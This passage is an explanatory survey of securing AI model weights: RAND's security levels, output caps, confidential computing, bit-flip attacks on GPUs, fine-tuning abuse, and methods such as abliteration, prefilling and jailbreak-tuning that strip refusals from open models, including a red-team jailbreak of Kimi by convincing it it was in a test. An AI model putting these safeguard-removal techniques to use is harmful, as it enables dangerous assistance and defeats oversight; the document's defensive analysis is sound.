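A dishonest owner could look for strange answers that a rival's model already gives and claim to have planted them. An honest owner can rule this out by depositing a hash of the questions and answers with an independent party before releasing the model. The owner also needs several question-answer pairs, because each becomes useless as evidence once it is public, when other developers might train on it by accident and a forger could train it into any model.

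### What resemblance can prove

If the owner planted no hidden marker for identifying copies, an investigator can only compare how the models behave. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which suspected copies answered much like a leading commercial model or described their own identity similarly, but note that some claims of copying are contested. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have been trained on many ChatGPT conversations from the web.

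Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. If two X-ray programs each mislabel 60 of 1,000 images independently, they should have about four mistakes in common. Sharing 40 would look suspicious, but some images are hard for every program, so an investigator would need to know how many mistakes unrelated programs share.

An appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues on decoding hidden reasoning, compares reasoning from Claude Opus with reasoning from the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In one example, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 solve a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. The researchers gave Kimi the first sentence of Opus's reasoning and let it continue. Kimi's reasoning then differed from Opus's in wording and some details, but the two visible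 answers began with the same heading, followed by nearly identical sentences on how to simplify the problem.

This is weak evidence of copying on its own. The borrowed sentence already named the simplification, and both models chose a standard method that other capable models might use. The matching heading and phrasing are harder to explain that way, but Kimi could have learned them from Claude's answers on the public web. A single example also doesn't show how often the two models differ.

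A more convincing comparison would use many problems chosen in advance and also run Kimi without the borrowed sentence. It would include models that could not have learned from Opus, such as those released before it, and test whether Kimi resembles Opus more than it resembles GPT or Gemini. If Kimi still resembled Opus unusually closely, the result would support the claim that Claude's outputs influenced it. It would not show whether those outputs came from fraudulent accounts, a reseller or the thousands of agent sessions that developers have posted online. Investigators would need account records, or a mark that the provider had given to only one customer, to establish the source.

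## Keeping the weights from being stolen

A thief who takes the weights has the complete model, and changing the passwords afterwards doesn't get it back. Copying a model through its answers gives a rival only a model that resembles the original, and the provider can interrupt the copying by closing accounts.

The thief can remove the refusals and also read the hidden reasoning, because the model now generates it on his own machine. With the hospital model, he can also test for as many patients' records as he likes without anyone seeing the requests. A company that publishes its weights accepts all of these risks.

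### How weights and access have leaked

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. Any outside tester or customer who receives the weights could leak them.

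There is less public evidence of theft by hackers. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone learned of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which attackers stole intellectual property, though not necessarily weights.

Employees have taken valuable material too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied text from internal files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He took know-how rather than weights, but employees with legitimate access could also take weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases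 people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND therefore recommends making such behaviour easy to report.

A thief with a stolen API key, the password a program uses to reach a model, can also use the model without stealing its weights. The malware in LiteLLM collected such keys. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud passwords to reach hosted language models, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The owner can cancel a stolen key, and the provider's filters usually still apply. A safety tester's key is more dangerous if it gives access to a version of the model with some safeguards switched off.

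An intruder who takes over the server gains more access. Also in 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months breaking into machines that ran Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many computers. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but someone with that much control of a server can often read the models on it too.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

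RAND sorts its 38 ways to steal model weights into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the login system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to supposedly closed networks (by wiretap, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and using people through bribery, extortion or a planted job applicant.

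The experts RAND consulted scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. They judged eight routes probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

Each security level has the number of the attacker class it should stop.

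| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Access lists and logs, two-step login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside experts try to break in |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, approval by two people |
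| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

The gap between the last two classes of attacker is large. RAND's fourth class includes states that can run more than 100 such operations a year, while the fifth covers the few operations those states prioritize most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation of the fifth class to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, over several years and with up to $1 billion.

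From level three up, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Level three needs two layers, level four needs four and level five needs eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, but their opinions on the top two ranged from the view that level-three measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered level five impossible to reach with existing products.

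### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. If the rating is right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a capable intelligence service.

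Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that the labs should be required to do a lot more.

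The Greek news site Newsit reports both companies' replies. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, and said protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security requiring cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this. In its August risk report, according to Free Press Journal, it acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers with advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The evidence against OpenAI comes more from the anonymous sources and Rosen. The rating estimates how well the companies would resist an attack, and doesn't mean that anyone has stolen their weights.

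### Fewer copies and fewer ways to reach them

At level two, RAND recommends that security staff either block unauthorised copies of the weights or search the network for them regularly. At level three, it also recommends keeping the weights in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else. An employee who needs another full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

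The company should encrypt every stored copy of the weights and keep the key in a separate system, so that anyone who steals a disk or a backup gets unreadable data. Encryption in storage doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

Changes to the software that handles the weights need approval from at least two people. At level four, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and putting it into effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a harmful change from one, approve it from the other, and finish before anyone came to work.

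Most employees who use the weights don't need to read them. The company can give these employees a narrow interface, a program that runs the model and returns only the result. It has to check such programs carefully for ways to extract the weights. For example, if a function returns one weight at a time, an employee can write a loop that calls it a trillion times to copy them all. A function that lets researchers choose any formula for measuring the model's error is also unsafe, because they could choose formulas whose results reveal the weights.

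RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with limited output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them. Some of its experts wanted to reduce access to no more than a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

### Limiting how much data can leave

The weights of a leading model are far larger than almost any data its developer needs to send out. The developer can therefore limit total outgoing data, so that even an intruder who has beaten every other defence would need a long time to steal the weights.

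Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying them out takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight while the staff are away. With a cap on outbound data of 100 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 20 days.

The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. RAND advises assuming that four bits per weight are enough for decent performance. If the company uses 16 bits per weight, compression leaves 500 gigabytes to move, which takes five days. The thief may not need all the weights either, because many large models consist of specialised parts, only some of which work on any one token. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

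| Limit on outgoing data | All weights (2 TB) | Compressed fourfold (500 GB) | A quarter of the compressed weights (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 5 days | 30 hours |
| 100 GB a year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The last row corresponds to RAND's example for level four, which limits the data leaving in a year to 5% of the size of the weights. RAND wants hardware to enforce this limit, for instance a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder who controls the computers could change a limit set in software.

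A cap on the data leaving through a cable counts customers' answers as well as stolen weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, or 4.5 kilobytes. A cap of 100 gigabytes a day therefore allows about 22 million answers a day, but a cap of 100 gigabytes a year allows only about 61,000 a day, far too few for a popular chatbot. If the provider raises the cap to serve its customers, a thief can also send out more data by disguising weights as answers. The encrypted reasoning that providers return to customers would make a particularly good disguise, since it already looks like random data.

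Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use less of the data allowance. The company can delete the model's reasoning before sending an answer, send a summary instead of full results, or keep programs that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly restrict legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and do that work great harm. Which view makes sense depends on how the model is used. A model that a company uses only for its own research may need to send out little, but a public service sends out text all day.

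Keeping copies at several sites also weakens the limit. If ten data centres each hold a copy and have their own limit, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish ten times as fast.

The hospital company's model is easier to steal. If it has eight billion 16-bit weights, it takes up 16 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it out in about two minutes at one gigabit per second. The company's summaries are short, so 10,000 a day might total only 20 megabytes, and the company could cap outgoing data at 40 megabytes a day. Copying out the full model would then take 400 days, or 100 days if it were compressed fourfold. But the starting model is public, so the thief needs only what the company changed. Many developers store their fine-tuning as a small add-on file. If that file is 100 megabytes, the thief could copy it out in two and a half days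 under the same cap.

### How confidential computing protects a running model

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. A processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. This could help the hospital company, which rents its servers and would otherwise have to trust the landlord's administrators. In simplified form, it works like this:

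1. During manufacture, the chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The company encrypts the weights and puts them on the server. It keeps the decryption key on another machine, the key server.
3. The processor starts the protected area and loads the program that will run the model. It encrypts whatever this area writes to memory, so other programs see only scrambled data.
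4. The processor calculates a hash of the program and its settings. The key server sends a random number, and the processor signs the hash and the number together:

statement = Sign(processor's secret key; hash of program and settings, random number)

5. The key server checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. It then compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
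6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it there.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

Steps 4 and 5 are attestation, which proves to the company what the machine is running before the company releases the key. If an intruder changes the program to save a copy of the weights, the hash changes and the key server withholds the key. But attestation, like the signature on a model file, doesn't show that what the company approved is free of flaws.

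Large models run on many AI chips, so the chips and the connections between them need protection too. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and the checking of programs still depend on the protected area of the accompanying CPU. They also warn that an attacker might combine several operations that the company has approved separately into one that leaks the weights. One possible solution is to approve only fixed combinations that someone has checked as a whole.

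RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as the next big step in protecting weights, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. RAND added that the protected area where the computation runs must also withstand physical attack, which the versions for AI chips didn't do.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

Two attacks published in 2025 showed that this omission matters. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and British universities built a device called Battering RAM for about $50. It sits between the processor and an older type of memory, and it bypassed both Intel's and AMD's protections. In October, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

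TEE.fail exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. To save time, they always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. A device on the memory connection can't read the contents, but it can recognise when a value repeats. The researchers worked out secret keys, including keys used for attestation, by watching these repeats while the processor signed data.

An attacker with such a key doesn't need to break into the protected area. He can sign a statement that an approved program is running in a protected area when his machine is fully open to him. The company's key server would accept the statement and send him the decryption key. The researchers also used the stolen keys to undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips.

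These attacks require someone to open the server and install a device, so a data centre technician could carry them out, but a remote hacker would need help from someone on site. Intel and AMD responded that their protections weren't meant to stop physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues say the same of commercial AI chips in 2026. Confidential computing therefore protects the hospital company well against a hacked or careless cloud provider, but much less well against a dishonest one.

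An attacker may not need to access the memory. A chip's power use, radio emissions and computing time vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, so someone who measures them can infer details of the model. In 2019 Batina and colleagues recovered the layout and weights of small networks from the radio emissions of simple chips. In 2024 researchers at North Carolina State University used the same kind of signal to work out the layout, though not the weights, of models running on a small Google AI chip.

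A data-centre chip does far more calculations at once, which makes the signals harder to separate, and a leading model has far more weights to recover. RAND's experts disagreed especially strongly about whether such attacks were feasible. RAND still includes defences against them at its top security level, such as adding noise and making every answer take the same time.

### The SL5 standard

If an attacker can extract secrets from a chip by standing next to it, the company has to control who gets near it. Physical access is the main concern of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the non-profit SL5 Task Force published as a first draft in March 2026. The standard builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to arrange, mainly buildings, hardware and staff. It aims to let AI companies reach level five by 2028 or 2029, within six months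 of deciding to.

The draft's building rules are based on those for the rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. The protected areas normally have no windows, and each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Two authorised people must always be present. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and the racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which reduces a signal's power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

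The company's protected network has no connection to the internet. The weights are in a more isolated part of it, called a weight enclave, where only tested and signed programs can run. Each enclave must fit in one building. To move more data out of an enclave than the outgoing limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these restrictions may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which companies might want to do when no single site has enough chips.

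They are also unsure whether encrypted links over long distances can withstand attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. The NSA gave more reason for doubt on 2 December, when it said that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah. A spy who records an encrypted transfer of weights today might be able to read it later, when the weights would be out of date but the personal data in them might not be.

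For hardware, the draft recommends that AI companies negotiate with chip makers before the chips are designed, because nobody can add a protected key store or tamper detection afterwards. It also recommends testing a sample of chips on delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned software.

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form, and people in the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their checks would be enough without official help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national programme for hardware, software, staff and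 facilities.

Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than any single security measure. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, predicts that without a change of course, companies will probably not reach security level five before AI can automate AI research. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone study, told TIME that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary security.

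### What security costs researchers

Many of these measures slow down the people who improve the models. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer may need to look at its weights, try something, and look again. RAND notes that popular tools for this work require full access to the weights, which breaks its level-three rules. The researcher can use an isolated room, but can't bring a phone or easily take results out. The work is harder still in a weight enclave, where Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming and require every new program to pass tests first.

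They would reduce the delay by running most experiments outside the enclave, including those that AI models design and carry out themselves. That helps only with experiments that don't use the protected weights. Rosen said that tighter security would slow the fine-tuning and improvement of models and have real economic costs, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. If only one company accepts the delay, it may fall behind its rivals, which is one argument for imposing the same rules on every company.

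The methods and design ideas that make models better, such as a cheaper way to train them, are even harder to protect. In July 2026 RAND extended its scheme to cover them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal such ideas and proposes five security levels for protecting them, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

A cap on outgoing data is almost useless for protecting an idea, which may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The same idea may also be in documents, chat messages, test results and several people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, dividing the work so that few people know the whole of an important method and someone who bribes one engineer learns only part of it.

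The lower levels mostly extend ordinary business security, and the third adds formal secrecy classifications and separate networks. At the top two, companies might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, and some measures could need government support. Researchers would also lose many of the casual conversations in which they catch each other's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which ideas justify these restrictions. An idea that rivals are likely to discover within a few months probably doesn't justify them.

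## Tampering with a released model

An intruder who reaches a model's weights may want to change them instead of copying them. A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because tampering doesn't require sending much data out. Changing a single bit can ruin a model. The provider can look for such changes and undo them while the model stays on its own machines, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights.

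### Swapping or editing the stored weights

The simplest attack is to replace the model file. Suppose an engineer at the hospital company has write access to the storage and swaps the weights for a copy he has fine-tuned to discuss identifiable patients. If the server checks the company's signature every time it loads the model, it will reject his file.

The server may still accept an old version of the company's own model, because the signature on that file is genuine. The company may have retired that version because of a jailbreak, which will now work again. The server therefore needs to accept only the exact version the company has approved, even if other versions have valid signatures.

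An attacker can also tamper with a model without changing its weights, by loosening a filter or deleting a line from the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. The signed version therefore has to include these settings too. Even then, a signature protects only the stored file. To run the model, the server copies the weights into its chips' memory, where an attacker may be able to alter them without changing the file.

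### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip renews it many times a second. Reading one row of memory drains a little charge from the rows beside it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads a row so often between two renewals that a bit in a neighbouring row changes from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. The program can do this without permission to write to the neighbouring row, which may belong to another customer.

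The damage depends on which bit changes. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. The value is

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The table shows what happens to a weight of 1/128, or 0.0078125, when one of its bits flips.

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01000 0000000000 | 0.0078125 |
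| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01000 0000000001 | 0.0078201 |
| Sign bit | 1 01000 0000000000 | −0.0078125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11000 0000000000 | 512 |

Setting the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and a weight of 512 among others of about a hundredth can outweigh all the rest. The neuron then passes a meaningless number on to every later layer.

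*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and turned off its error correction. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do. The card has a defence that detects heavily used memory rows and refreshes their neighbours. It seemed to track only 16 rows at a time, so the researchers got past it by reading up to 24 rows in rotation.

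The researchers searched four sections of the memory and found only eight bits they could flip. To use one, the attacker reserved the block of memory around it and released that block just before the victim's program requested memory, so that the victim's weights were stored over that bit. The researchers made 50 attempts on each of five image classifiers, which took about half an hour per model, and reported the worst damage.

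One flip in the highest exponent bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other four models fell to 0.12% or less, about the same as guessing among 1,000 labels. Flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Error correction would have stopped this attack. The card stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair any single-bit flip, and all eight flips were of this kind. Lin and colleagues found that turning on error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the memory. They found no flips on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different kind of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop card.

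### Stronger attacks since 2025

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to get much more control. They changed the card's page tables, which determine which parts of the memory each program can use, and could then read and write all of the memory. They cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by altering one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices. This left the weights unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the tampering. They also read a language model's weights out of the memory, so the attack can be used to steal models too.

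GPUBreach still needed error correction to be off. This is realistic, since the researchers found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with it off by default.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that error correction isn't enough. They read the rows beside their target more often than the decoy rows, and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with GPUHammer's 16. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. Error correction can repair one flip in a block and detect two, but it may treat three as one and change the wrong bit, leaving the corruption undetected.

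On an A6000 with error correction on, the GPUThor attack produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect. A detected error stops the card, so an attacker could crash it about once an hour. The card also kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough to exploit the error on computers that don't restrict the card's access to main memory. The undetected error could be exploited even with that restriction. Both methods gave the attacker complete control of the host computer. Preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes.

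Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA's main data-centre chips use. The danger is therefore greatest for small companies that use cheaper workstation cards, as the hospital company might. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to research computing sites, reports that NVIDIA has updated its advice but that the attack has no CVE number, the usual catalogue entry for a security flaw. A scanner that looks only for catalogued flaws won't report it.

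Language models are vulnerable to flipped bits too. *SBFA* (2025) cites an earlier attack that caused large drops in accuracy with three to ten flips, and claims to do the same with one. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that make a model generate text endlessly, so the provider would pay for useless computation. The attack targets the router layers, which choose the specialised parts of the model that work on each token.

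A model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests is harder to spot than one that writes nonsense or never stops, which a provider would soon notice. The GPUThor paper cites an attack, PrisonBreak, that jailbreaks language models with at most 25 bit flips. Such attacks must flip particular bits, so the attacker needs memory with many flippable bits. *TFL* (2026), which describes a targeted attack with at most 50 flips, used a machine with about 5.5 million. The eight bits that GPUHammer flipped would rarely have been the ones an attacker needed, but GPUThor found enough flippable bits to make precise attacks on GPUs more plausible.

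The hospital company should turn on error correction and avoid sharing cards with strangers. NVIDIA's confidential computing helps because it gives a whole card to one customer. But GPUThor also works from an ordinary program on an unshared machine, so a malicious library that the company installs could still carry out the attack.

### Abusing a fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy through the API. An attacker can use this service to train away the model's refusals. Other customers' models don't change, but the attacker gets a capable model that will help with requests the original refused.

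An attacker needs very little data to stop a released model from refusing harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that the model has usually already learned the dangerous material in pre-training. The attacker only has to remove the refusals, which is much easier than teaching the model that material.

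The provider can screen the uploaded examples, but it has to catch nearly all the harmful ones. If ten harmful examples are enough, and a customer hides 500 among 20,000 ordinary ones, a filter that catches 98% of the harmful ones still lets ten through. The customer may also choose examples that look harmless individually. The plot summaries that got models to reproduce copyrighted novels would probably have passed any screen for dangerous content.

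Even honest customers can weaken a model's safeguards, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes the model refuse less. The provider should therefore test every fine-tuned copy before the customer gets access, using the same forbidden requests as for the original. This catches accidental damage and crude attacks, whatever the training data looked like. It can miss a copy that an attacker has trained to comply only when a request contains a trigger or has a particular style, so the provider should also keep account monitoring and the filters outside the model on for fine-tuned copies.

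A provider that runs the training can also mix safety examples into the customer's data or repair the model afterwards, as Hossain and colleagues describe. A developer can use neither defence when someone else fine-tunes the model on their own computer.

### Noticing that a model has changed

The provider can regularly recompute the stored file's hashes and compare them with the signed version. Doing the same for the copy in memory would reveal flipped weights, but not GPUBreach's change to the library unless the check also covers the program code. An attacker who controls the whole machine could hide changes by feeding the checking program the original data. Attestation helps little against changes in memory, because it typically describes what the machine loaded at the start, and the bits may flip later.

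The card's error correction system counts the errors it has repaired, and a sudden rise in that count can reveal a Rowhammer attack in progress. But GPUThor found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that the card replaces an affected row with a spare only if it recognises the error as serious.

A provider can also test the model's behaviour, which doesn't require knowing how an attacker might have changed it. The hospital company could send its model 200 fixed cases every night, with randomness turned off, and compare the summaries with stored ones. Damage like GPUHammer's would be obvious after a few cases. A subtler change that affects 1% of cases might go unnoticed, since the chance that none of the 200 reveals it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The company should keep the cases secret, because an attacker who knows them can keep those answers the same.

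Exact comparison also causes false alarms. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change a word in the output. The company can reduce these false alarms by running a reference copy on a separate, trusted machine and comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. Rounding changes these probabilities very slightly, while tampering that matters should change at least some of them much more.

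A customer, who sees only text, has to compare rates. Suppose that a clinic once measured that the model refused 950 of 1,000 forbidden requests, and that it now refuses 920 of a similar set. If nothing had changed, the difference between the two rates would have a standard deviation of

√(0.935 × 0.065 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.011

where 0.935 is the average of the two rates. The observed drop of 0.03 is about 2.7 standard deviations, and a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 150 comparisons. With only 100 requests in each set, the same drop would mean very little.

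A clinic that ran this test daily at this alarm level would have two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before accusing anyone. Even a real difference doesn't prove tampering, because the provider may have updated the model or compressed it to save money. Providers could make such tests more useful by announcing their changes.

### Going back to an earlier version

If a provider finds that its model has been altered, it can stop serving that model and load an earlier version. It needs a copy the attacker could not have reached, ideally in storage that nobody can overwrite, with the hashes recorded elsewhere. It also needs the filters, instructions and software that went with that version, because an older model may fail in new ways when given notes in a newer format.

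The provider has to know when the change happened, or it may restore a copy that the attacker had already altered. Logs of who wrote to the storage and the results of the nightly tests help date the change. If the fault came from the training data, as with the contractor's backdoor, every version trained since that data was added has the fault, and the provider has to restore one from before then.

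Reloading the weights repairs any flipped bits, but an attacker's program still running on the same card can flip them again. If the attacker gained control of the host computer, the provider should rebuild it from a clean system before running anything on it.

The hospital company would also have to deal with the summaries that the altered model had already written, since a doctor may have relied on one. It therefore needs a record of which version wrote each summary, so that it can send the affected ones back to the clinics for checking. The company would be wise to practise restoring the model and recalling summaries before an emergency, because a first attempt under pressure is likely to go badly.

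### Removing the safeguards from open weights

None of this is possible with published weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that nobody can withdraw all existing copies of a model after a public release. Users can check that their copy matches the developer's signature, but a person who wants an altered model will ignore the signature.

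The usual way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Each training step makes such answers more likely, and the model soon complies with requests that weren't in the examples. This takes little compute with methods that train only a small add-on to the weights.

Abliteration, a term CBS News found in the names of thousands of uploaded models, doesn't need training. Someone runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts and finds the difference between the average internal activity for each set. That difference gives a direction, and in many models activity along it largely determines whether the model refuses. The person then edits the weights so that the model no longer produces activity along that direction. Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

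Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest of the 2026 tests. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five variants with added defences. For each attack on each model, they searched 40 settings. They also required the altered model to keep at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with harmful requests is not much use to a criminal if tampering has destroyed its knowledge.

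All 21 models failed against at least one attack. After the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. The most damaging method was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. These models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models, but the result gives developers of larger models little reason to expect theirs to resist tampering.

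Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change an open model. Mindgard told CBS News that it had jailbroken Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a test environment. Kimi then gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. The exercise took a week. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in such findings. But anyone who runs an open model controls its system instructions, and Moonshot would have no way to see what they do.

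### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. The best-known early attempt is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It includes simulated attacks in the training:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how harmful the copy has become.
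3. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful copy.
4. The developer also trains the original on ordinary text to keep it useful, then repeats the process with other attacks.

In symbols, the training looks for weights w that make

harm(attack(w)) + λ · (loss on ordinary text)

as small as possible, where λ sets how much weight ordinary usefulness gets. The aim is to find weights from which an attacker's training makes slow progress.

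TAR's developers tested its biosecurity safeguards with 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most ran for 500 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. TAR withstood many of the attacks, whereas the older safeguards failed against most of them. TAR did less well against some attacks that trained only a small part of the model, which suggests that its resistance was partly specific to the attacks used in training.

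TAR did worse in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it as a comparison, citing two teams who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues included it among their 21 models, all of which failed. They also cite a review of the field, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

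Kuo and colleagues examined whether an attacker needs fine-tuning. They tested abliteration and prefilling against TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning severely damage the model's general abilities. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue. The table shows how often an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers on one of their benchmarks.

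| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
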